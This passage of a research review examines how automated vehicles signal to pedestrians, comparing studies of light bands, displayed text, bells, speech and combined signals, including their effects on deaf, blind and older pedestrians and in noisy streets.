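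The close match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that early notice explains most of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that the timing could have produced the faster decisions. They also tested three versions of the light, which showed that the car was braking, that it had detected the pedestrian, or both, and found no significant difference in decision times. Participants had been told that a car with an active signal would definitely stop, so the results apply to people who had good reason to trust the signal.

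In the last trial, another car turned into the street from the right as soon as the participant pressed the button. Only two people looked that way while crossing, and the researchers counted a near miss in the other 96.8% of cases. Every participant had a signal in this trial, so it can't show whether the light made them careless. In the ordinary trials, participants checked the other direction about as often with a signal as without one.

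### Steady and changing light on a car and a bus

The German experiment also included a steady light band, which showed only that the car was driving itself. The band had no significant effect on when people decided to cross or how certain they were. This is consistent with the timing example, since a light that never changes can't show whether the car will stop.

In *One Solution Fits all?*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl found that a steady light did worse than no light. They showed 155 people, aged 16 to 77, videos of an automated car and an automated bus in a shared space, a street area with few traffic rules and a limit of 20 km/h. The vehicles yielded in every video. The experiment was online, but it used a virtual street and precisely controlled braking, much like the laboratory studies.

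On a scale from 1 to 7, perceived safety averaged 5.52 with a changing light, 4.62 with no light and 3.68 with a steady light. Participants also felt better informed with no light (3.90) than with the steady light (3.49). Lau and colleagues had explained all the signals beforehand, and they suggest that the steady light disappointed people who expected more information. That could explain why the steady light lowered ratings here but did not delay decisions in the walking experiment. The safety question also covered whether the vehicle's behaviour enhanced safety, so the answers may partly reflect approval of the vehicle.

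The light band again had three changing versions. In one, it pulsed slowly while the vehicle braked and faster before it drove off. In another, a segment of light followed the pedestrian as they crossed. The third combined the two. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the three versions, so adding a second message to the light brought no measurable gain. People did feel more in control with the segment that followed them than with the pulsing band.

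Participants felt slightly safer with the car (4.71) than with the bus (4.48), and changing lights made them feel safer with both. They always saw the car first, which may have affected this comparison. They also saw the vehicle without a light before either lit version, which could have inflated the benefit of the changing light. De Clercq and co-workers varied the order and found a similar effect of size. When vehicles drove on, participants felt safe 20% of the time with a small Smart car and 16% with a large Ford pickup truck.

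### One light band for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

More recently, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested the signal in busier traffic. In *eHMI for All*, 40 people aged 21 to 30 walked as pedestrians, drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and cycled on a stationary bicycle in virtual reality. A cyan light band on all four sides of the AV pulsed slowly when it yielded, and participants were not told what this meant.

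In the pedestrian scenes, automated and conventional cars shared the near lane, and conventional cars in the far lane did not stop. Some scenes also included bystanders or a cyclist who cut across the participant's path. The ratings in the table combine all three roles.

| Measure | Without the light band | With the light band |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Satisfaction (-2 to +2) | -0.04 | 0.88 |
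| Usefulness (-2 to +2) | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Time before a driver entered the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Time before a cyclist entered the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |
| Time before a pedestrian entered the street | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The light improved the ratings by similar amounts in all three roles, but its effects on behaviour differed. Drivers entered the junction sooner, cyclists entered later, and pedestrians showed no reliable change. Colley, Kopp and colleagues argue that one design could serve every kind of road user. The ratings support this, but the cyclists' later entry is a reason to test it further.

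The light may have had an effect even though none was measurable in pedestrians' timing. Their times varied by seven to nine seconds around the average, so a gain of one second would have been hard to detect. They may also have been waiting for a gap in the far lane, where a signal on the AV couldn't help. According to the paper's main text, the light began to blink when the car intended to yield, but according to a caption, it began when the car had fully stopped. If the caption is right, the light gave pedestrians no advance notice of the stop.

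A cyclist crossing the pedestrian's path had a clearer effect. Pedestrians took 18.1 seconds to enter the street with this distraction, compared with 14.4 seconds without any distraction.

### The dispute over whether pedestrians need signals

De Winter and Dodou gave their paper the subtitle "Gimmick or necessity?" because fellow researchers had told them informally that the signals seemed more like a gimmick. They set out three arguments against signals and five in favour, but reach no final verdict.

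The first argument against signals is that pedestrians rely mainly on a vehicle's motion and rarely get gestures from drivers, so signals would have little to replace when there is no driver. The paper cites research by Moore and colleagues in which pedestrians hardly changed how they walked when a car had nobody in the driver's seat.

A second objection is that researchers cannot agree on a design and have barely studied what happens when two AVs signal to the same pedestrian. De Winter and Dodou accept that these problems may never be solved, in which case it could be best to have no signal. A third objection is that signals can distract or confuse pedestrians, or lead them to rely on the signals too much.

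Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon note that signals shorten a crossing by about one second, which might not justify their cost. However, this argument is based only on the time saved. In the experiment by Colley, Kopp and colleagues, participants rated the encounter as safer and less demanding even though pedestrians did not enter the street measurably sooner.

De Winter and Dodou, however, argue that an AV can offer something a human driver can't, because it plans its next action and a signal can show that plan before the car's speed changes. They call this "superhuman performance", and their main example is de Clercq's earliest signal. Their argument holds even if nothing is missing from present-day traffic.

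Another of their arguments depends on eye contact. They cite an online experiment by Onkhar and co-workers in which eye contact from the driver had no effect while the car was far away, but made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting. A signal would then replace the eye contact that is lost when there is no driver. This fits awkwardly with their first argument, which treats a signal as an addition to ordinary traffic. The first argument is easier to defend because it holds even if eye contact matters very little.

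De Winter and Dodou also point out that people can misread a vehicle's motion. In 36 of 56 European junction crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist involved had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some had wrongly assumed that the driver had seen them and would respond. A yielding signal would not necessarily have prevented these crashes, because a vehicle that has not detected someone would not yield or signal to them. The paper also suggests an early signal that the vehicle is about to turn, which could help in some cases.

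It is also difficult to design vehicle movements that communicate more clearly. Sripada and co-workers showed 1,104 people animations of a car that moved sideways within its lane to indicate that it would stop. The movement had a fairly small effect, and few participants seemed to understand what it meant. Many thought that the car was avoiding them or that something had gone wrong.

The remaining arguments are that people say they want signals and that signals could do more than announce a stop. In one virtual-reality experiment, the AV displayed "I SEE YOU" when a pedestrian made a hand gesture, and people stopped gesturing sooner. This kind of message shows pedestrians that the car has detected them, which the car's speed alone can't show unambiguously.

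Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether pedestrians can cross without a signal with whether a signal improves the crossing. Evidence that people rely on a vehicle's motion shows that they can cross without one. Testing whether a signal improves the crossing requires experiments that vary both the braking and the signal, because a signal may add little when the braking is clear and more when it isn't.

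### Varying the braking and the signal together

Tian and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 23 people aged 22 to 29. Participants watched videos in which a car 50 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, slowed and stopped where they stood. It braked gently, hard, or gently at first and then hard near the end. A small screen above the grille either stayed off or showed green Chinese text meaning "please cross". Participants swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed, then rated their anxiety and the risk.

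Without the text, harder braking made people less willing to cross around the moment when the car stopped, and they took longer to feel sure of it. The text raised willingness in all three braking conditions. The increase became clear about three seconds before the car stopped when it braked gently or changed its braking partway, and about two seconds before when it braked hard throughout. With the text, people also felt less anxious and saw less risk, and the differences between the braking styles shrank.

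The text, an explicit invitation to cross, reduced the effect of harsh braking but didn't remove it. Even with the text, people were significantly more willing to cross in front of the gently braking car than the hard-braking one, from three seconds before the stop until one second after it.

The text signal helped most when the car's motion was ambiguous, though its effect was only slightly larger than with consistently hard braking. In interviews, participants said that the car that slowed gently at first seemed to be yielding, but then kept up enough speed to make them doubt it. Pedestrians can therefore learn much of what they need from good braking, as critics of signals argue, but a signal can help when the braking is unclear.

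The researchers suggest that signals could give AVs more freedom to brake in ways that suit their occupants. This could be bad for pedestrians, because a car that brakes late has less room to correct a mistake, even if a signal makes late braking feel acceptable.

### Older pedestrians and emergency stops

An experiment with older people shows why feeling safe in front of a hard-braking car may be a problem. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 younger adults (average age 25) with 20 older adults (average age 67.5). Participants wore a headset and rated the safety of eight ways of yielding, from 0 (totally unsafe) to 100 (totally safe). The car used one of four braking patterns, including an emergency stop over eight metres, and stopped either two or five metres away.

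Without a signal, older participants rated the safety of the emergency stop five metres away at 67, compared with 51 among younger participants. As passengers in a driving simulator, the older participants rated the same stop 36 points lower. They therefore recognised the braking as abrupt when on board, but seem to have had trouble seeing this from the kerb.

The signal combined a display on the grille with a crosswalk projected onto the road. While the car slowed, the signal showed a hand in an amber square and a blinking amber crosswalk to tell the pedestrian to wait. Once the car had stopped, it showed a green walking figure, the words "Veuillez traverser" ("please cross") and a green crosswalk. Unlike the signals that let people start crossing earlier, this one discouraged them from crossing until the car had stopped.

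With the signal, the two age groups no longer differed significantly in their ratings of the emergency stop five metres away. For the emergency stop at two metres, the gap between them shrank from 15 points to 10. The ranking of the braking patterns stayed much the same, so participants were still judging the car's motion. Two of the gentler stops at two metres now scored above 80.

Bellet and colleagues conclude that the signal helped older people judge the braking more accurately. But everyone experienced all eight stops without the signal first, so practice could explain some of the change. The gap between the groups would also shrink if younger people began to feel safer, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the older group's judgment improved.

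Acceptance rose more clearly with the signal. As pedestrians, older participants gave AVs an acceptance score of 56 out of 100 without it and 93 with it, while younger participants' score rose from 72 to a similar level. Older participants welcomed the signal, but these scores don't measure whether it would protect them.

### Changes in behaviour without a measured gain in safety

Some laboratory researchers have begun to measure danger as well as perceived safety. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with automated trucks. With one visual signal, called "environment-aware", pedestrians watched the nearer vehicle for longer before setting off and then crossed the first lane faster. The researchers interpret this as greater caution, but the signal did not significantly improve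 the study's safety indicators.

With a projected signal, by contrast, pedestrians spent less time watching the nearer vehicle and crossed the second lane more slowly. The researchers suggest that the slower walk may also reflect caution, although it kept people in the road for longer.

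## Laboratory experiments with sounds and speech

A pedestrian has to look at a car to see its lights but can hear a loudspeaker from any direction. A sound can reach someone who is reading a phone, standing behind a parked van or unable to see. It also reaches people who have no use for it, such as residents and pedestrians for whom the car is not stopping. Speech adds a language barrier, and with any sound, a pedestrian may not be able to tell which of several approaching cars made it. Hearing aids do not reliably help with this and can make it harder.

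Background noise can make a vehicle's sound signals hard to hear, but few researchers have studied this. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi et al., 2026) cites a review that found only 29% of eHMI studies included environmental sounds, usually to make a simulation more realistic. In open air, a sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A signal that measures 65 decibels 2 metres from the loudspeaker therefore measures only about 51 at 10 metres, which is below the background level of about 58 on a fairly quiet city street. People can sometimes pick out a distinctive sound below the general noise level, but designers can't count on it. Turning up the volume would add to the noise for everyone else, and a 10-decibel increase sounds roughly twice as loud. More than 20% of Europeans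 already live with harmful levels of transport noise (Xu et al., 2026).

### The warning sound of electric cars

Quiet electric cars must already make an artificial sound at low speed. In 2008, researchers at the University of California, Riverside recorded a petrol car and a hybrid running on its electric motor, both approaching at 8 km/h. Listeners could tell which direction the petrol car was coming from when it was 11 metres away. They could tell the hybrid's direction only when it was 3.4 metres away, less than two seconds before it would have reached them.

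Evidence that this quietness causes crashes is mixed. In 2009, the US road safety agency found that hybrids were twice as likely as petrol cars to hit a pedestrian while slowing, reversing or parking. In 2011, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found little correlation between how noisy most vehicles were and how often they hit pedestrians.

The European Union has required a warning sound on new electric and hybrid models since July 2019, and on all newly registered ones since July 2021. The sound must be continuous at speeds up to 20 km/h and measure between 56 and 75 decibels. The US rule applies up to 30 km/h. At higher speeds, the tyres and wind make enough noise without it.

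A vehicle's warning sound lets pedestrians know that it is nearby, and changes in pitch can suggest whether it is speeding up or slowing down. However, a car creeping forward with no plan to stop sounds much the same as one that is about to let someone cross. An intention sound, such as a bell or a voice saying "I'm stopping", starts because the car has decided to yield.

The European warning sound also comes too late to give much notice of a stop. A car that brakes evenly from 50 km/h, as in the earlier example, slows to 20 km/h after about 3.5 seconds, when it is only 6.4 metres from the pedestrian. An intention sound can begin before the car brakes. Designers can also combine the two sounds, as Dey, Senan and colleagues did with their hum. However, Pelikan and Jung found in real traffic that humming showed a vehicle's presence but was not enough for other purposes.

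### Horn, music or a spoken message

Early researchers compared very different kinds of sound. Deb, Strawderman and Carruth (2018), in *Investigating pedestrian suggestions for external features on fully autonomous vehicles*, had 30 people walk across a virtual crosswalk in front of an AV. The car sounded a horn, played music, said "safe to cross" or made no added sound. They also varied what the car displayed, including a walking silhouette, the word "braking" and a smiling face.

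Participants preferred the spoken message to the other sounds, but the visual signals had a much larger effect on their willingness to start crossing, so the preference for speech isn't evidence that speech changed how they crossed. Their favourite displays were the walking silhouette and "braking".

The choice of sounds also gave speech an advantage, because the voice was the only sound with an explicit message that the pedestrian could cross. Drivers use a horn to warn people or tell them to get out of the way, and music has no agreed meaning in traffic. A familiar sound that already means "cross", such as the beeping of a pedestrian crossing, would have been a stronger alternative to speech.

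Deb and colleagues also surveyed participants' receptivity to AVs before and after the experiment, and it rose significantly. They attribute the rise to the signals, though participants had also gained experience with the car by then. Women and people over 30 reacted most positively. People who said they often behaved aggressively toward other road users gave AVs poor ratings even with the signals.

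Hudson and co-workers (2019) also found that people preferred speech to music, but their team included Deb and Carruth, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Neither included deaf people or tested how well the sounds worked at different noise levels, and some later researchers have replaced "safe to cross" with messages about the car itself.

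### Speech for people who cannot see the car

Blind pedestrians can't see a car's lights or watch it slow down. In *Including People with Impairments from the Start*, Colley, Walch and colleagues (2019) reviewed 29 publications and found that more than 65% of the proposed designs relied only on vision. They also interviewed two people with visual impairments, which was enough for first impressions but not for comparing designs.

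*Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop and a virtual-reality experiment. In the workshop, blind and low-vision people responded better to speech than to the other sound signals. The virtual-reality experiment compared a short message, "Cross", with a longer one, "I'm stopping, you can cross". According to Xu and colleagues, the longer message reduced mental load for blind and low-vision people.

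"Cross" leaves a blind listener to work out what the car is doing and why it is safe to go, while the longer message explains both. But the longer message also gives permission instead of an order, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the softer wording. A person who can't see the next lane has fewer ways to check whether "you can cross" is true.

Speech also becomes harder to manage when several AVs are present. Colley and colleagues proposed an "omniscient narrator", one AV that speaks for all the relevant AVs. This would avoid the confusion of several voices, but the speaking AV would need data on the others' planned movements, and it couldn't guarantee what a human driver would do.

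Speech will not suit every group that ordinary visual designs overlook. *Evaluation of Common External Communication Concepts of Automated Vehicles* (Haimerl, Colley and Riener, 2022) used online videos to compare signals with participants who did and did not have intellectual disabilities. Sound-only signals did worse than visual signals or signals that combined the two.

### A bell and a voice against city noise

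Xu and colleagues tested whether sounds still help when a street is noisy. Of their 36 participants in Britain, 25 identified as hearing and 11 as deaf or hard of hearing. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and walked on a platform that kept them in place. They had to cross a two-lane road with no marked crossing. AVs passed in the near lane at 40 to 50 km/h, about two and a half seconds apart, until one yielded.

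The yielding car played a bell sound, spoke, or made no added sound, against a quiet or loud background. Each participant crossed twice in each of the six conditions, and the order varied between participants. The quiet background was street conversation, averaging 58 decibels. The loud one combined a busy market with a construction site and averaged 70 decibels, with peaks of 79.

Even without an added bell or voice, the car pulsed a cyan light band and displayed "STOPPING" as soon as it began to yield, then "STOPPED" when it came to rest. It also made tyre noise and, below 20 km/h, an electric-vehicle warning sound. The results therefore show what a bell or voice adds to a car that already communicates visually, but not how well either sound would work alone.

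The bell and the voice started 1.5 seconds after the car began to yield. The bell rang three times while the car slowed, and the voice said "I'm stopping" three times. Once the car had stopped, the bell rang about every 2.1 seconds, or the voice said "I'm stopped" about every 1.8 seconds, until the pedestrian had passed the first lane. Both sounds averaged about 65 decibels at 2 metres, so even close to the car they were quieter on average than the loud background.

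After each condition, participants rated perceived safety from -3 to +3 and mental load on a 21-point scale, where a lower score means less effort. The table shows the averages for all 36 participants. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages Xu and colleagues report.

| Added sound | Perceived safety, quiet | Perceived safety, loud | Mental load, quiet | Mental load, loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
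| None | about 1.1 | about 1.0 | 5.5 | about 6.0 |
| Bell | 1.66 | 1.36 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Speech | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

Speech worked best in the quiet setting, but its effectiveness dropped the most in the loud one. In noise, mental load was about as high with speech as with no added sound, presumably because people had to strain to make out the words. The bell was also significantly less effective in noise, though its effectiveness dropped less than that of speech. The paper gives the bell an overall perceived-safety average of 1.15, which doesn't fit the averages in the table and is probably a misprint for 1.51.

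Noise also lowered trust from 3.73 to 3.55 on a five-point scale and usefulness from 0.65 to 0.26 on a scale from -2 to +2. It had no significant overall effect on satisfaction.

On average across the quiet and loud settings, hearing participants rated the car better on all five measures when it had either of the added sounds.

| Hearing participants' ratings | No added sound | Bell | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
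| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.36 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Usefulness (-2 to +2) | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Satisfaction (-2 to +2) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Mental load (21-point scale) | 6.22 | 4.34 | 4.50 |

The bell and speech did not differ significantly on any measure. Speech was clearly preferred to a horn and music, but a bell that repeats as the car yields comes closer to speech. Still, fifteen participants said the bell's meaning was unclear or that they hardly associated it with traffic, and one compared it to a church bell. Four recognised it from trams, level crossings or pedestrian crossings. The voice was easier to understand, but two people found it odd for a car to say "I am", and five wanted longer pauses between the messages.

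The better ratings did not come with a measurable change in behaviour. The number of times people stepped into the road before the car had stopped did not differ significantly between quiet and noise, between the three sound conditions or between the two groups. The researchers also found no reliable difference in how long people took to step out or how long they looked at the car and its displays. No crashes occurred in the 432 crossings.

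One likely reason is that the light and text came on 1.5 seconds before either sound, so the sound mostly confirmed what people could already see. Of the 36 participants, 26 said they could cross without the added sound, though 11 of them said it gave them confidence or a backup in case they missed the visual signal. In another virtual-reality experiment by Xu and colleagues, speech also raised perceived safety (from 1.17 to 1.68) without changing when people stepped out. In a Wizard-of-Oz study by Bindschädel and colleagues, however, people decided to cross sooner when they heard what the car was about to do.

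The noise experiment probably understates how much noise on a real street can interfere, because the researchers kept the volume at levels safe for participants' hearing and the background was fairly constant. Earlier research by Tapiro and co-workers used sudden sounds such as sirens and a shop alarm, and participants took longer to decide and accepted smaller gaps in traffic.

### What 11 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants can show

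The bell and speech did not significantly improve any of the ratings among the 11 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. Their perceived safety averaged about 1.2 whether the car added a bell, speech or nothing. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were also older than the hearing participants (54 years on average, compared with 26) and reported less interest in AVs and less knowledge of them. Any of these differences could help explain why they found the car's signals less useful overall, with an average rating of -0.08 compared with 0.69.

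All 11 people in the small group used hearing aids or implants. In the quiet setting, nine could hear the bell and ten could hear at least some of the speech. In the loud setting, three could hear only the speech, four could hear only the bell, two could hear both and two could hear neither. All 25 hearing participants could hear the speech in both settings, and only four missed the bell in the loud one.

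The degree of hearing loss did not fully explain these differences. One man with profound loss in both ears heard both sounds in both settings, while another with the same degree of loss heard neither sound in either setting. Their devices may have mattered, since some hearing aids amplify speech and others filter out background noise. Three participants' hearing aids seem to have filtered out the bell as noise. Xu and colleagues did not record the devices' models or settings, so they couldn't test this explanation.

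These results show that a car can't rely on either sound to reach everyone, but they are too limited to estimate how many people would miss either one. Five of the 11 participants heard the speech in the loud setting. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 70%.

The contrast with the other experiment by Xu and colleagues is another reason for caution. In that experiment, speech improved perceived safety by amounts that did not differ significantly between the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants and the 16 hearing participants. Several of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants had only mild hearing loss or normal hearing in one ear, whereas nine of the 11 in the noise experiment had severe or profound loss in both ears. The background was also quieter than in the noise experiment. Findings about deaf and hard-of-hearing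 pedestrians can therefore depend heavily on who takes part and how noisy the street is.

People can also misunderstand speech when they hear only part of it. One participant in the noise experiment caught only "stop" from "I'm stopped", which sounds like an order to the pedestrian rather than a description of the car. The longer messages that helped blind and low-vision people also give hard-of-hearing listeners more words to miss. Two participants suggested a deeper voice, because people with high-frequency hearing loss may struggle to hear a high-pitched one.

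## Early experiments in which combined signals were preferred

In several early experiments, pedestrians preferred an AV that signalled in more than one way, usually with a visual signal and a sound. Most of these experiments asked people which design they liked or thought best, and few measured whether people understood the car sooner.

### Why a second channel might help

The usual argument for combining visual and sound signals comes from the psychologist Christopher Wickens. According to his multiple resource theory, people have several partly separate pools of attention, and two activities interfere less when they draw on different pools. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, so a driver watching the road can listen to directions but can't easily read a map. Similarly, a pedestrian should be able to listen to one car while watching another.

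Dey and colleagues extended the argument in their experiment with a light band, a bell and a hum. They predicted that people would understand a yielding car sooner if a sound accompanied the light, because they could process both at once. Shmueli and Degani, in *eHMI Design*, also start from Wickens's theory in their work for General Motors. However, the theory is mainly about doing two tasks at once. It explains why pedestrians can hear a signal without taking their eyes off the road, but gives less reason to think that hearing a message helps someone who has already seen it understand it sooner.

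A second signal could also help as a backup. Suppose 60% of pedestrians notice a light within one second and 60% notice a sound, independently of each other. If either signal conveys the whole message, 84% of people get it within the second, because only 16% (40% of 40%) miss both. If people need both signals to understand the message, only 36% get it in time. Adding a second signal can therefore make a message easier or harder to catch, depending on whether each signal carries the whole message or only part of it.

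### Repeating and complementary signals

Combined signals can be repeating, as when a display reads "STOP" and a voice says "stop", or complementary, with each signal conveying something different. Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018), in *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, built a prototype with complementary signals. A voice on the pedestrian's phone said "I can see you" to show that the vehicle had detected them, and a mechanical hand on the vehicle waved them across to show that they could go. A beep with a written "STOP" is complementary in a looser sense, since the beep attracts attention and the text gives the meaning.

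Pedestrians may need more effort to process repeated information. Dey and colleagues point to the redundancy principle in Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning, which holds that people learn less well when they have to coordinate two versions of the same information. The principle may apply only loosely to crossing a road, because pedestrians don't have to memorise the signal. A second signal can also distract or annoy people even when they understand it.

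Complementary signals can seem to contradict each other. A car that has detected a pedestrian but is not going to stop can still accurately give the message "I can see you". A pedestrian who hears this while a red light is showing may not know which signal to act on. One of Mahadevan's participants said that people expect a driver who has seen them to slow down, "but you never know".

### A waving hand, a phone and a street lamp

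Mahadevan and colleagues first had people with interface design experience sketch their own ideas. Of the 34 designs that ten people produced, 22 conveyed both that the vehicle had detected the pedestrian and what it would do next. The researchers then built four prototypes, each with at least two kinds of signal.

| Prototype | On the vehicle | Beside the road | In the pedestrian's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
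| Vehicle only | LED strip with four colours; a voice announcing a stop or start | – | – |
| Vehicle and street | A voice telling pedestrians that the vehicle sees them and that they can cross | Three coloured lamps | – |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | Animated face whose eyes follow the pedestrian | – | Phone that vibrates when it is safe to cross |
| Mixed | Waving mechanical hand | Three coloured lamps | Phone that says "I can see you" |

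Ten people tried the prototypes in an empty corridor, where a remote-controlled Segway approached at 5 km/h, and they walked across if they chose to. Another ten stood in a closed-off part of a car park while a car approached at 10 km/h, and they only indicated whether they would cross. Two researchers sat in the car, but participants were told that neither was controlling it.

In the corridor, six of the ten people chose the mixed prototype as the most effective. In the car park, five of the ten chose the combination of vehicle and street signals. The face with the vibrating phone came last in both places. People found the eyes ambiguous. Some weren't sure whether the phone had vibrated, and some thought they might mistake the vibration for a text message.

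Participants disagreed about the mixed prototype because they used its signals differently. One person in the corridor liked having many signs that it was safe, and the researchers suggest that people who missed one could rely on the others. A participant in the car park waited longer because they wanted every signal to agree: "First the light, then the phone, and then the hand." The researchers cite work on information overload, in which extra information improves decisions up to a threshold and then makes them worse, but they could not say where that threshold lies for a pedestrian.

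The change in preference may have other causes. The two groups were small, the vehicles differed in size and speed, and the researchers shortened the spoken messages and simplified the lights between the two experiments. A single device can also overload people. The LED strip had four states, and one participant had to check the instruction sheet to remember what the colours meant.

Participants rated all four prototypes above the vehicle without signals, although they always met the plain vehicle first. Every prototype combined signals, so the experiment can't show that a combination works better than a good single signal. The signals also didn't replace cues from the vehicle's motion. One participant in the corridor considered speed the most important cue and sometimes crossed before some or all of the signals had played.

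Half of the participants said the signals reduced their responsibility for deciding when to cross. One reasoned that if the car gave every sign to go and something went wrong, the car would be entirely at fault. Pedestrians may feel safer when several signals agree, but they may also be less inclined to check for themselves, which would be dangerous if all the signals depended on the same mistaken decision by the vehicle.

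### Smiles, arrows and voices

In *Evaluation of Multimodal External Human–Machine Interface for Driverless Vehicles*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested signals alone and together. On a virtual two-way road, the car showed a smile, an arrow or nothing, with or without a sound. The sound was a human voice when the car yielded and a warning sound when it did not. This gave twelve combinations of signals and driving behaviour, and participants completed 36 trials in about half an hour.

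The table gives the average percentage score for each combination, from the part of the analysis that the researchers classed as objective.

| Signal | Car yields (sound is a voice) | Car does not yield (sound is a warning) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 75.5% |
| Smile | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| Sound | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| Arrow | 92.8% | 71.6% |
| Smile and sound | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| Arrow and sound | 95.7% | 63.1% |

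When the car yielded, both combinations scored higher than any single signal. The voice added about ten points to the smile but only three to the arrow, which already scored 93% on its own and had little room to improve. Scores within each of these conditions varied by five to ten points around the average.

Dou and colleagues concluded that combined signals made the encounter safer and more satisfactory than single ones, and that the visual part had the greatest effect. Of the single signals, the arrow raised the score most, by 13 points, compared with 11 for the voice. But the smile, which is also visual, raised it by only five. These results provide little evidence about sight and hearing in general, because only three designs were compared and a clearer face or a vaguer voice could have changed their order.

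In their main statistical comparison, Dou and colleagues report a median of 91.6% for "multimodal" signals and 77.9% for "single-modal" ones, a highly significant difference. However, they treat the car's movement as a channel, so an arrow on a braking car already counts as multimodal. The five yielding conditions with any signal average 91.5%, almost the same as the multimodal figure, while the single-modal figure is close to the score for the car without signals. The comparison therefore seems to be between cars with and without signals, which makes it good evidence that a signal helps, but not that two signals do better than one.

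The medians for individual conditions need similar caution. In the yielding results, the median listed for the smile matches the value the paper gives elsewhere for the arrow, so some medians seem to be in the wrong rows. The averages follow a more plausible order.

When the car didn't yield, combining signals had no consistent effect. The arrow and warning sound together had the lowest score, but the smile and warning sound together scored slightly closer to the plain car than the warning sound alone did. Scores varied by 12 to 18 points around these averages, so most of the differences are too small to interpret.

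Participants also ranked the combinations by which would make them feel "safer and comfortable" when crossing. The ranking combined perceived safety with satisfaction, so a participant who felt safer with a voice but disliked listening to it could not report both. Symptoms of simulator sickness more than tripled over the 36 trials, which may have affected how comfortable participants felt by the end.

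A smaller virtual-reality experiment reached a similar result with different signals. *How Pedestrian-AV Interaction Is Affected by the eHMI* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2021) tested text, symbols and a human-like voice on 12 participants, who found combinations of sight and sound more appealing than either alone. They liked a symbol with the voice best. This pairing makes sense because a pedestrian can recognise a symbol at a glance and the voice removes doubt about what it means.

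Twelve people are enough to reveal a serious problem with a design but too few to show which design people prefer. If eight of them had chosen the symbol and voice, for instance, the share of similar people who would choose that combination could plausibly be between 35% and 90%.

### Warnings from a parked car

Ahn and Lim (2022), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Visual and Auditory Signals According to Different Levels*, varied how much information each signal carried. In their scenario, set at night, a parked AV blocks the view between a pedestrian and the driver of an approaching car, and warns the pedestrian to stop. They filmed the scene with a 360-degree camera, and 36 students aged 20 to 31 watched it through a headset.

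The less informative signals were a light band and a beep, and the more informative ones were the word "stop" on a display and a voice saying it. The eight designs were the four signals alone and the four possible pairings of a visual signal with a sound. Participants saw two designs at a time and chose the one they thought better for preventing the accident. Each participant judged seven of the 28 possible pairs. The group judged each pair nine times in total, so every design appeared in 63 comparisons.

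| Design | Times chosen, out of 63 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text and beep | 56 | 89% |
| Text and voice | 45 | 71% |
| Light band and beep | 45 | 71% |
| Light band and voice | 42 | 67% |
| Text | 20 | 32% |
| Beep | 19 | 30% |
| Light band | 15 | 24% |
| Voice | 10 | 16% |

A combination of two signals was preferred to a single signal in 134 of 144 comparisons. These totals come from subtracting the comparisons within each group of four. Text with a beep was the clear favourite according to the counts, which contradict a sentence in the paper that names the light band with the voice.

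Ahn and Lim conclude that signals work best when they complement each other, and that giving the full message through both channels is excessive. The favourite, text with a beep, fits this conclusion, since the beep gets attention and the text explains it. But text with voice, which repeats the message, did exactly as well as the light band with the beep and slightly better than the light band with the voice. Complementary signals are also not enough if neither has a clear meaning. Three people complained that the light band and beep together conveyed very little.

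People's dislike of the voice explains much of the gap between the two text designs. The voice was the least popular signal on its own. Seven comments called it frightening or unpleasant, while five said it was too soft to sound urgent. The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each design a worth, *w*, so that the chance of people choosing design A over design B is *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B)). The odds favoured the beep over the voice by 2.4 to 1 when people heard the sounds alone and by 3.2 to 1 when each accompanied the text. Repeating the word may have made the design less popular, but most of the voice's disadvantage was present without the text. A fair test of repetition would need a voice that people liked.

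After taking off the headset, participants rated how clearly and how urgently each of the eight designs conveyed its meaning. Text with a beep scored highest on both. Text with a voice was slightly behind for clarity and further behind for urgency, which again suggests that the tone of the voice lowered its ratings more than the repetition did. Participants gave these ratings from memory, although they could replay a design on a computer screen.

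Sound mattered more in an earlier experiment by the same team. For *Comparative Study on Differences in User Reaction by Visual and Auditory Signals*, Ahn, Lim and Kim (2021) ran a Wizard-of-Oz study with 18 participants in situations where the AV was close to the pedestrian. They measured how people responded and how quickly, and asked how strong the warnings seemed. Sound worked better than visual signals in most situations, and people rated its warnings more highly, but combining the two helped people understand the message best.

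The later result, in which a written "stop" did slightly better than a beep and clearly better than a voice, doesn't have to conflict with this. A sudden sound could make someone react faster even if that person rates it as less clear when calmly comparing designs. Sound also has an advantage at close range and in an emergency, when the pedestrian may not be looking at the car.

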